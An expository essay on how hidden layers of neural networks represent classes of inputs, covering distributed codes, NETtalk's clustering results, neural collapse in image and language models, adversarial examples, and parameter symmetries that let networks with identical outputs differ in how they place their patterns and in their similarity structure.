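# How hidden layers encode classes of inputs: similar patterns, arbitrary placement and the limits of reading single units

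## Activation patterns and the claim that their placement is arbitrary

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the connection's weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its own activity. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds a description of an image, a word or a sound, and the output layer gives the network's answer. The layers in between are hidden, meaning that no experimenter sets their activity or specifies what it should be. Training changes the weights gradually until the outputs are close to the right answers, and what the hidden units come to represent is a by-product of those changes.

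An input's activation pattern is the list of values that the units of a hidden layer take for that input. The pattern of two units can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the pattern of 80 units is a point in an 80-dimensional space. In both cases, the distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each unit's two values. Patterns are similar when their points are close together.

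Since the 1980s, researchers have reported that inputs of the same kind often produce similar activation patterns. They have also reported that two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights can represent the same inputs as similar, even though completely different units carry the patterns. A layer's similarity structure is the table of similarities between the patterns for every pair of inputs, regardless of which units carry them. Placement refers to which units, or which directions in activation space, carry the pattern for a given class.

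### One unit per thing, or many

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can represent an entity. In a local code, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed code, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Local codes are easy to read and to wire by hand. The argument for distributed codes is largely about what happens when the network learns something new.

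Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. With a local code, learning about chimpanzees doesn't change predictions about gorillas, because the gorilla unit has its own connections. When the facts are unrelated, this spillover is harmful, and Hinton and colleagues call it interference.

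They also showed that units with vague individual meanings can make a precise code. For example, n units can encode the position of a dot on a plane. Each unit switches on when the dot falls inside its own circular zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. As the dot moves along a straight line, the code changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within r of it, so the number of distinguishable positions grows in proportion to n × r. In a space of k dimensions it grows as n × r^(k−1), so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate for a feature with six dimensions. Larger zones make each active unit less informative about the feature but make the combination far more informative. The scheme breaks down when many features are close together, because every zone then contains several of them.

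A small simulation in the same work used such a code to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings. Each of the network's 20 intermediate units served many words, and after long training it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit missing, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. The failures were spread over several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word.

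Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, complained that people used "distributed" for everything from a code that engages every unit in the system to one in which two units share a concept. He thought neither extreme, one neuron per concept or all neurons for every concept, could be right for the brain. The hidden layer of NETtalk, a 1987 network, also fell between these extremes.

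### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The task mixes rules with exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one. Its 203 input units formed seven groups of 29, with one unit per letter and three more for punctuation and word boundaries. It also had a hidden layer of 80 units and 26 output units, most of which stood for features of articulation such as voicing or the position of the tongue. The connection weights and a variable threshold for each unit added up to 18,629 adjustable numbers.

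Every weight began as a random value between −0.3 and 0.3. Hinton (1986) explained in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that the learning procedure is deterministic, so two hidden units with the same connections and starting weights would always stay identical. Small random differences in the starting weights let the units develop different roles.

The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words. They first looked at the hidden units directly and found that each input strongly activated about 20% of them, while most of the rest had little or no activity. That is too many active units for a local code and too few for one that uses the whole layer. Some units were easy to describe, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

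They then turned to the patterns. English spelling, as the training words showed it, contained 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" with the sound /k/. For each correspondence they averaged the activity of every hidden unit over all the cases in which it occurred. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, and a clustering procedure sorted the points into a tree. Such a procedure begins with every point as a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one is left. (Here the distance between two groups was the distance between their most remote members.)

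The tree split first into vowels and consonants, with no exceptions. The vowels then divided by letter, so the various sounds of "a" were grouped together. The consonants were grouped more by sound. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, give the example of /p/ and /b/, which were very close together.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees showed the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. According to Churchland and Sejnowski, these differences were mostly among the consonants, and the vowels were arranged the same way in every network analysed. After training many networks to about equal performance, Sejnowski and Rosenberg could say what some hidden units did, but could not find single units in different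 networks that did the same thing. They did find groups of units whose joint activity served the same function across networks, such as telling vowels from consonants.

This is still about the clearest illustration of the subject, but the evidence is thin in places. It covers only three networks. The points are averages, which can look tidy even when the individual inputs scatter widely. There is no numerical measure of how alike the three trees were. There is also no description of a search for matching units, only a statement that none were found, so a more systematic comparison might have found some.

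Much of the tree also depends on the set-up. In a follow-up, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) analysed a version with 80 hidden units and a separate output unit for each phoneme, so that no articulatory features entered the training. Vowels and consonants separated again, apart from a couple of stray symbols. Below that level the order was reversed, with vowels grouped by where in the mouth the speaker forms them and consonants by the letter that usually spells them. It's hard to say what caused the reversal, because Rosenberg had also averaged over phonemes instead of letter-and-sound pairs and had measured similarity by correlation instead of distance. He did find that English vowel spellings already carry much of the information about tongue position, so a network could pick it up from the text alone. Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989), in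 *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, rebuilt NETtalk, trained it on both English and Spanish, and likewise concluded that the results depend heavily on the statistics of the input. The three original networks agreed with one another, but they had the same data, coding and analysis, and differed only in their starting weights.

### Two units and three inputs

An invented case with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Networks A and B each receive pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck, and their hidden units take the values below. (NETtalk's units ran from 0 to 1; these can also go negative.)

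| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

No input has the same pattern in both networks. The distances nevertheless agree:

- Cat to dog is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63 in A, and √(0.6² + 0.2²) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63 in B.
- Cat to truck is √(2² + 0²) = 2 in A, and √(1.2² + 1.6²) = √4 = 2 in B.
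- Dog to truck is √(1.8² + 0.6²) = √3.6 ≈ 1.90 in A, and √(0.6² + 1.8²) = √3.6 ≈ 1.90 in B.

In both networks, the activation patterns for the two animals are close together, and the pattern for the truck is far from both. The two networks could not be told apart from these distances alone.

Someone recording from single units would describe the two networks quite differently. In A, unit 1 is high for both animals and low for the truck, so it looks like an animal detector. In B, unit 1 is positive for the cat, zero for the dog and negative for the truck, which fits no everyday category. Renumbering the units would not make the networks match. Unit 2 in B behaves roughly like A's animal detector, but B has no unit that responds only to the dog, as unit 2 in A does. B's patterns are A's patterns rotated by about 53 degrees. The rotation keeps every distance between patterns the same but mixes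 the units. If the weights in the next layer are adjusted to suit, the two networks can also give identical answers.

The arrangement can be placed arbitrarily as a whole, but a single class can't be moved freely within it without changing the similarity structure. Once the cat and the truck are placed in A, the distances allow only two positions for the dog, (0.8, 0.6) and its mirror image (0.8, −0.6).

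This example leaves open how far real networks have the same freedom. Feldman had already rejected a stronger argument of this kind, which held that a code with many active units and a code with one are really the same because a change of axes turns the first into the second. One of his reasons was that real units apply a threshold to their summed input, and the algebra of changing axes no longer holds once they do. His objection doesn't affect the distances calculated above, but it suggests that some rotations of the space may matter to a network that has to compute with its units.

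### Three claims that can come apart

Discussions of results like NETtalk's tend to run three claims together:

- Similar inputs get similar activation patterns.
- The placement of those patterns is arbitrary.
- Single units therefore cannot be interpreted.

Each of these claims can be true or false without the others, and NETtalk's input and output layers illustrate this for the first two. In the output layer, /p/ and /b/ have similar codes because both are labial stops and differ only in voicing. But training does not determine the placement, because the experimenters chose which output unit stands for voicing, and it is the same unit in every run. In the input layer, placement is arbitrary, since any unit in a group could have stood for any letter, but the letters' codes are all equally far apart, so none are especially similar.

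Calling the placement "arbitrary" means that it could have been different and the network would have done its task equally well, not that it is random. Hinton discussed networks in which the experimenter assigns each concept a pattern at random. He pointed out that this destroys what is most useful about a distributed code, since similar concepts no longer have similar patterns and new knowledge no longer spreads sensibly from one to another. In a trained network, chance enters through the starting weights and sometimes the order of the examples, but training then adjusts the weights systematically.

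An arbitrary placement can still be meaningful. Hinton and colleagues called the link between a word's spelling and its meaning "arbitrary" because knowing what some strings of letters mean doesn't help anyone guess what a new one means. English could have used another string for cats, but "cat" still means something definite to people who know English. Similarly, within network A, unit 1 does separate animals from trucks.

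This is why the last claim's conclusion does not follow from its premise. We can find a distinction in one network even if another network would have put it elsewhere. Hinton himself, for example, trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a single input unit, so the input did not show who resembled whom, and the network had to form their patterns on six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through the facts, one of the six mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nothing in the task ties generation to that particular unit, but the unit's meaning is still clear, although Hinton had helped by shrinking every weight slightly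 after each update to make the weights easier to interpret.

Even if every training run put the same response in the same unit, there would be other reasons to doubt readings of single units. Churchland and Sejnowski describe a network that learned to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden units responded best to oriented bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex that many researchers had taken for detectors of object boundaries, but in this network the hidden units served to extract curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski argue that to learn what such a unit does, one has to examine where its output goes as well as what excites it.

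## How similar inputs come to have similar activation patterns

Two pictures can be similar in their pixels, in the everyday class people assign them to, or in the output a task requires for them. These similarities often occur together, but a white cat in snow and a black cat on a sofa share a class and hardly any pixel values. Before training, the weights hold no information about classes or required outputs, so only the pixels can affect how similar two activation patterns are. Training makes the required outputs affect this similarity too, and everyday classes then matter to the extent that they match similarities in pixels or outputs. The same is true of text, with words in place of pixels.

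### Before training

Many networks use hidden units called ReLUs, which output the weighted total of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is "on" when the total is positive and "off" when it isn't, and an input's on/off code lists the state of every unit. *ReLU Code Space* (Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues, 2020) compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of units that are on for one input and off for the other.

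Even a layer with random weights gives similar activation patterns to inputs with similar pixels. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, and the units have no bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of the inputs). Let x and y be two input vectors separated by an angle θ, and let w be the vector of one unit's weights.

1. The unit is on for x when w·x is positive, which happens when w points less than 90 degrees away from x.
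2. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects w·x and w·y. Gaussian weights favour no direction, so this part is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle.
3. The directions that turn the unit on for x make up a half-circle with x at its middle, and likewise for y. One half-circle is the other turned by θ, so there are two wedges, each of angle θ, that belong to only one of them.
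4. The unit's state differs between the two inputs when w points into a wedge. The chance of this is 2θ/2π = θ/π.

In a layer of 1,000 units, we should therefore expect 1,000 × 18/180 = 100 units to differ for two inputs 18 degrees apart, and 500 for two inputs at right angles. The actual count varies with the random draw of the weights, with a standard deviation of roughly 9 units at 18 degrees and 16 at 90. Changing the seed changes which units differ but not the expected count. Of the 100 units that differ under one seed at 18 degrees, only about 10 would also differ under another, as expected by chance.

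The patterns of values behave much like the codes. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle between their patterns in a wide layer is close to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Inputs 18 degrees apart therefore produce patterns about 17 degrees apart, and inputs 90 degrees apart produce patterns about 71 degrees apart. More similar inputs produce more similar patterns without any learning.

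"Similar" here means only that the angle between two inputs is small. Doubling the brightness of a picture doesn't change its angle to any other picture, so it doesn't change the code. But if a thin bright line on a black background shifts sideways by its own width, the old and new images have no bright pixels in common. That puts them at right angles, so their codes should differ in half the units, even though people would still call them the same drawing.

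### From similar pixels to the same class

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, studied how training affects on/off codes. They trained networks on MNIST (70,000 small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck). Some networks were plain, with one or five hidden layers, and others were convolutional networks of several standard designs. For each image, the researchers recorded whether each ReLU unit was on or off.

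They then asked whether simple procedures could recover the classes from the codes. K-means sorts the codes into ten groups by closeness without using the labels, and He and colleagues afterwards matched groups to digits in the way that gave the highest accuracy. The nearest-neighbour method does use labels, since it classifies an image by the labels of the images whose codes are closest. The results for MNIST were:

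| Network | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

In four of the five networks, images of the same digit had codes so close together that labels were hardly needed to group them. In the DenseNet, an image's nearest neighbours nearly always showed the same digit, but the ten digits did not form ten compact groups. This may be because the DenseNet was small. Its convolutions had between 3 and 12 channels, compared with 32 to 256 in the VGG network, and when He and colleagues widened the hidden layer of the plain MNIST networks, K-means accuracy rose from about 25% to about 70%. The plain networks' codes for CIFAR-10 were much less orderly. Their nearest-neighbour accuracy was only about 50%, which is about how well those networks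 classified the photographs.

Codes within a class were close but rarely identical. If n images have m different codes, the "redundancy ratio" is (n − m)/n. This ratio was near zero in almost every case, so nearly every training image had its own code. This is why He and colleagues compare networks to hash encoders, which give each item a short code for looking it up. But the ratio was also almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST, whose codes were of little use for telling digits apart. Random weights are therefore enough to give images distinct codes, and training makes the codes within a class close to each other.

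When He and colleagues fed random points to networks they had trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8, meaning that 1,000 such inputs shared fewer than 200 codes. Their explanation is that training divides the input space more finely around the data and leaves distant regions as they were. I put less weight on this result than on the others. They drew the points from a ball of radius 1 and considered them comparable in scale to the images. But in 784 dimensions nearly all of such a ball lies close to its surface, so the points had a length of about 1, while an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 9. If the units had biases, as they usually do, inputs so close to zero could share codes simply because the biases outweighed them.

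Through the layers of a classifier, the similarity between activation patterns gradually comes to depend less on pixels and more on class. In a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 40 units per layer, the first layer gave almost every image its own code but grouped the classes poorly. Later layers let more images share a code and grouped the classes better, and the last layer alone grouped them about as well as all the layers together. Shepeleva and colleagues saw the same trend in a VGG network that classified MNIST digits. They saw the reverse in an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. The digits formed visible clusters in its lower layers but were not well separated in its higher layers. This evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the codes, which can distort distances, but it fits the idea that the similarities a network develops depend on the output it is trained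 to produce.

### Why training pulls a class together

The last hidden layer of a classifier feeds a linear readout. For a pattern h, the readout gives each class c a score w_c·h, where w_c is the list of weights for that class. The network converts the scores into probabilities p_c, and training lowers the loss, which is −log p for the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the change in h that lowers the loss fastest is

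w_cat − Σ p_c w_c,

that is, the readout weights for "cat" minus the average of all the readout weights, weighted by the current probabilities. Every cat picture therefore gets a push towards the cat weights and away from whichever classes the network confuses it with. At the same time, each cat picture adds a little of its own pattern to the cat weights. The patterns move towards the weights and the weights move towards the patterns.

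However, training can't change one input's pattern alone, because all inputs share the same weights. When training adds a small multiple of an input x to the weights of a first-layer unit, the unit's weighted sum for another input y changes by that multiple of x·y. The patterns for inputs with similar pixels therefore tend to change together until reducing the loss requires them to differ. This suggests that patterns should group by similarity of input early in training and by required output later, and several experiments have found that order.

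### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) focused on what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 networks across three architectures, seven image datasets and a range of learning rates, and analysed the best one for each pairing of architecture and dataset.

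In that layer, the patterns for training images of the same class converged towards their class mean. The class means also settled into a symmetrical arrangement. After centring (subtracting the average of all the class means), they had nearly equal lengths and nearly equal angles between them. The readout weights for each class lined up with its mean, so classifying an image amounted to picking the nearest class mean. Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse.

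The size of the angle follows from the symmetry. If K vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which must be zero, so c = −1/(K − 1). With three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. The class mean for cats is then as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks, whereas in the invented two-unit networks A and B the cat was much nearer to the dog. In a fully collapsed layer, the similarity of two inputs' patterns depends only on whether the inputs have the same required output.

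Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that centring forces the average cosine of K equally long vectors to be −1/(K − 1), whatever their arrangement. Suppose that cat and dog share one point while truck and ship share the opposite point. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for four equally spaced classes. Only the spread of the cosines can show whether the angles are equal. Papyan and colleagues did measure the spread, and it fell towards zero during training, so the objection does not apply to their result. Abrahao withdraws some of his own earlier claims that relied on the average.

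These results concern images the network trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to test images. They also describe settings in which more collapse on the training images accompanied worse performance on new ones. Papyan and colleagues had found that test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 pairings when training continued past zero error, although the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. So the activation pattern for a new picture of a cat may well be closer to the cat mean than to any other class mean, but we shouldn't expect it to coincide with the patterns for the training cats.

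### What survives within a collapsed class

Much of the theory of neural collapse assumes that training can set each last-layer pattern freely, regardless of the input, so it can't be used to determine whether the input still matters. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by training a ResNet-18 on labels that did not match the natural classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little regard to meaning, such as cat with ship and airplane with dog, and gave each pair one label.

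By the usual measures, the patterns collapsed into five clusters. But cats and ships still formed two separate groups within their cluster, even after 1,000 passes through the data. To find out how much information remained, Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an automatic procedure that did not use the original labels. They trained a linear readout on the ten resulting groups and tested it on new images from the original ten classes. The readout classified more than 93% of them correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. However, the researchers had to specify the number of groups, and they matched groups to class names in the way that gave the best score.

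They also tried the opposite change, splitting each of the ten classes at random into two, so that two pictures of cats could require different outputs. Early in training the patterns formed ten clusters, matching the original classes. Later the patterns separated according to the twenty labels, though a trace of the ten classes remained. With the merged labels, too, the natural classes appeared first and the labels affected the patterns later.

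When several classes share one label, how separate their activation patterns remain seems to depend on how different the inputs look. Yang and colleagues used the official groupings of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. Within the vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. Random groupings of the same classes left the members much better separated. In the experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes, the separation appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and it was stronger with some training settings than with others.

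### Collapse in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If we treat the next token as the class, neural collapse would give all texts with the same next token the same activation pattern, erasing every other similarity between them. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) ask how language models still come to represent meaning, given that a long stretch of text almost never occurs twice with different continuations.

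Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consisted of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, and the required output was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The inputs contained only variants of each attribute, such as "dark red" or "light red" for red. They correlated each network's similarity structure with two ideal tables. One listed the number of attributes each pair of inputs shared, so that a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue star. The other recorded only whether the two labels were the same.

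After 30 passes through the data, the patterns closely followed the shared attributes, with a correlation near 1 in some networks. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards equal separation of the eight labels. The largest networks showed both the strongest early grouping and the most equal later separation, so the early grouping was not due to limited capacity. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same set of labels, which is presumably how the networks came to group them.

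In the other two languages, which had a more elaborate grammar, the early grouping also weakened but did not disappear. A much simpler model went through the same two phases. Zhao and colleagues report that it settled into equal separation only because it rescaled every pattern to the same length. Without the rescaling, it kept the grouping by attribute permanently. Long training therefore does not produce neural collapse in every design.

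These results don't automatically apply to real language models. Zhao and colleagues note that their networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models train mostly on new text. In real text, short phrases also recur with different continuations, which gives language models another source of information about which words are alike.

Abrahao measured how far collapse goes in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He collected the patterns in a late hidden layer, grouped them by the token that came next, and then grouped the tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the total variance was among texts with the same next token, and only 4% to 12% was between the broad categories. In GPT-2 XL, whose category means are abnormally close to lying on one line, the figures were 69% and 28%. These results are very far from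 collapse. The phrase "similar inputs get similar patterns" can therefore mislead, since texts that share a next token can have widely scattered patterns.

The reason, according to Abrahao, is that a language model has to do more than name one token. It assigns probabilities to all of them, and those probabilities depend on the context. He proves a lower limit on the scatter for a category of two words. Let D be the mean squared distance of the category's patterns from their average, q the average probability of one of the words, and I the information that the context gives about which word comes next. Let R be an upper bound on the length of the difference between the two words' readout weights. Then

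D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I/R².

The patterns can coincide only if context has no bearing on the choice, in which case I is zero. Abrahao checked a closely related inequality, which sets a minimum for the variance of the difference between the two words' scores, on 286 pairs of words from four models. It held for every pair, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum, so the minimum accounts for only a small part of the variance.

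Abrahao also followed the Pythia family of models through training. The share of variance between categories rose abruptly within the first hundred steps, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand, and fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training. The early peak and decline resemble what Zhao and colleagues saw. But in four of the six model sizes, the share then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. We would not have expected this from Zhao and colleagues' small networks. Abrahao's work is a recent single-author preprint, and its models are small by current standards.

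### Where the claim fails

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. When the input is an image, the original and altered versions have nearly the same pixels, people put them in the same class, and the task requires the same output for both. Yet their last-layer activation patterns fall on different sides of a boundary between classes.

A small change to an input can greatly change a unit's total if the change is chosen to suit the unit's weights. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit's weights are all 1 or −1, and every number in the photograph shifts by 0.01. If the shifts go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.55. If each number shifts up where its weight is 1 and down where its weight is −1, the total rises by 30.7, although the altered photograph is no further from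 the original. The θ/π result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the weights are random with respect to the inputs, and an attacker chooses the alteration to suit the weights.

Neural collapse makes networks somewhat harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. For each pairing of network and dataset, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images and used DeepFool to look for the smallest alteration that changed the network's answer. They measured the length of the alteration as a fraction of the length of the image. Between the first point of zero training error and the end of training, this fraction rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the pairings. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few pairings probably account for most of the gain.

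Some tasks require different outputs for inputs that look alike. Suppose the input is a string of a hundred numbers, each 1 or −1, and the task is to say whether the count of −1s is even. Changing any one number reverses the answer, but the two strings are only 11.5 degrees apart, so an untrained layer gives them codes that differ in about 6% of the units. A network that solves the task must separate strings that are almost identical and group others that have little in common. Yang and colleagues' merged classes are an example of such grouping with real photographs, since cats and ships ended up in one cluster only because they shared a label.

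Other layers keep inputs of one class apart because they are trained to do so. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, trained networks on unlabelled images to make the on/off codes of different images differ in as many units as possible. Each code had to identify its image even after noise had flipped some of its bits. Only altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and mirror images, counted as similar, so two cats counted as no more alike than a cat and a truck. The classes were still easy to separate in the resulting patterns, and a linear readout trained on them afterwards classified CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs about as well as competing methods, or better.

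## Why networks that behave alike can place their patterns differently

A network's output depends on its hidden units only through the weighted sums that the next layer computes from them. The hidden layer can therefore change a good deal without affecting the output, as long as the next layer's weights change to compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such changes, limits its strictest definition to those that leave the output the same for every possible input, not just for the inputs in some dataset. Several of these changes are easy to make by hand.

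### Changes that leave the output alone

Suppose two hidden units swap positions and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. The next layer then adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the network's output doesn't change. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that this holds for any activation function that acts on each unit separately, because reordering the units before or after applying the function gives the same result. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so NETtalk's 80 hidden units can be arranged into about 7 × 10^118 networks with identical output.

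We can also multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α. This multiplies its activity by α, so dividing its outgoing weights by α keeps the network's output the same. Such scaling doesn't work for NETtalk's units, because their activity levels off at 0 and 1. But we can reverse the signs of a NETtalk unit's incoming weights and threshold, which changes its activity from a to 1 − a. We can then keep the output the same by reversing the signs of its outgoing weights and shifting the thresholds in the next layer.

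We can also add units without changing the network's output. One way is to copy a unit and split its outgoing weights between the original and the copy. Another is to add a unit with any incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

Linear networks, which have no activation function between their layers, are the freest. We can multiply every hidden pattern by any invertible matrix Q, meaning any combination of turning, stretching and shearing that another matrix can reverse, and multiply the outgoing weights by that reverse matrix, Q⁻¹. (A ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of Q, because it treats positive and negative values of each unit differently.)

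These changes affect the distances between patterns in different ways. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each unit, so the effect of each change is easy to see.

| Change to the hidden layer | Compensation in the next layer | Effect on squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Reorder the weights to match | None |
| Multiply a ReLU unit by α | Divide the weights on that unit by α | The unit's term grows by a factor of α² |
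| Copy a unit | Split the weights between the two | The unit's term counts twice |
| Add a unit | Give it a weight of zero | A new term, which can be anything |
| Multiply all patterns by Q (linear networks) | Multiply the weights by Q⁻¹ | None if Q is a rotation or reflection; otherwise distances generally change |

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, sorts these transformations by what they preserve. Reorderings, rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles. Multiplying every unit by the same number preserves the angles and changes all distances in proportion. Multiplying by an invertible matrix generally preserves neither distances nor angles.

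### Similarity itself can change

The invented networks A and B show both possibilities. Suppose the task is to score the cat 1, the dog 0.8 and the truck −1. Network A does this with readout weights (1, 0), which copy unit 1. Network B does it with weights (0.6, 0.8), which give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for the cat, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the dog and −1 for the truck. The 53-degree rotation that turns A's patterns into B's, keeping all distances the same, also turns A's readout weights into B's.

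Multiplying A's second unit by 10 leaves the cat at (1, 0) and the truck at (−1, 0), but moves the dog from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 6). The readout (1, 0) still gives 1 for the cat, 0.8 for the dog and −1 for the truck. The distance from cat to truck is still 2, but the distance from cat to dog has grown from 0.63 to √(0.2² + 6²) ≈ 6.0, so the cat's activation pattern is now closer to the truck's than to the dog's.

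Stretching a unit can leave the outputs unchanged even when the readout uses that unit, as long as its readout weight shrinks to compensate. If the network had a second output with weights (0, 1), its scores would be 0, 0.6 and 0. After the stretch, weights of (0, 0.1) give exactly the same scores. Networks with identical outputs can therefore differ in their similarity structure, as well as in which units carry it.

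Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function. They catalogued the known changes that preserve a network's function and proved that the effects of these changes on the hidden patterns can all be produced by adding, duplicating and scaling units, or reversing one of these steps. A change of sign, for example, is a scaling by −1.

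Theiss and colleagues give an example using XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced six different ReLU networks with two hidden units each. These fell into two families that solve the task with different functions, and the similarity structures of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The network still computed exactly the same function, but its similarity structure became more like the other family's. The original units' contribution to that structure was still nearly uncorrelated with the other family's structure, so the resemblance came entirely from the added units, which had no effect on the output.

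### What the data fix in a linear network

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much hidden patterns can vary without changing the output, in a case simple enough to solve completely. Their networks have one hidden layer and no activation function. If W₁ is the matrix of incoming weights and W₂ the matrix of outgoing weights, an input x has the hidden pattern W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so networks that divide this product differently between their two layers can produce the same outputs from different hidden patterns.

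They analysed every pair of matrices that brings the mean squared error on the training data to its minimum, regardless of how a network might have arrived there. The hidden layer has to be at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer, whichever is narrower, but the result needs no assumptions about the structure of the data. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution:

- General linear solutions are all the pairs with the lowest possible training error.
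- Least-squares solutions are those with the smallest product W₂W₁, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Their output ignores any direction of the input space that the training inputs do not occupy.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared hidden activations on the training data plus squared outgoing weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared weights in both layers.

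General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any similarity structure. An invertible matrix Q can reshape the patterns, and the hidden layer can also carry details of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the outgoing weights cancel them. In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the similarity structure, so the patterns can differ only by rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues call the first kind of pattern task-agnostic and the second task-specific.

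A single unit illustrates why small norms have this effect. Suppose its incoming weight times its outgoing weight must equal 4. Weights of 1 and 4 work, and their squares add up to 17. Weights of 0.5 and 8 also work, but their squares add up to 64.25. The sum is smallest, at 8, when both weights are 2 or both are −2. Keeping the squares small therefore removes the freedom to stretch. Rotating a whole layer doesn't change the sum of the squares, so the freedom to rotate remains.

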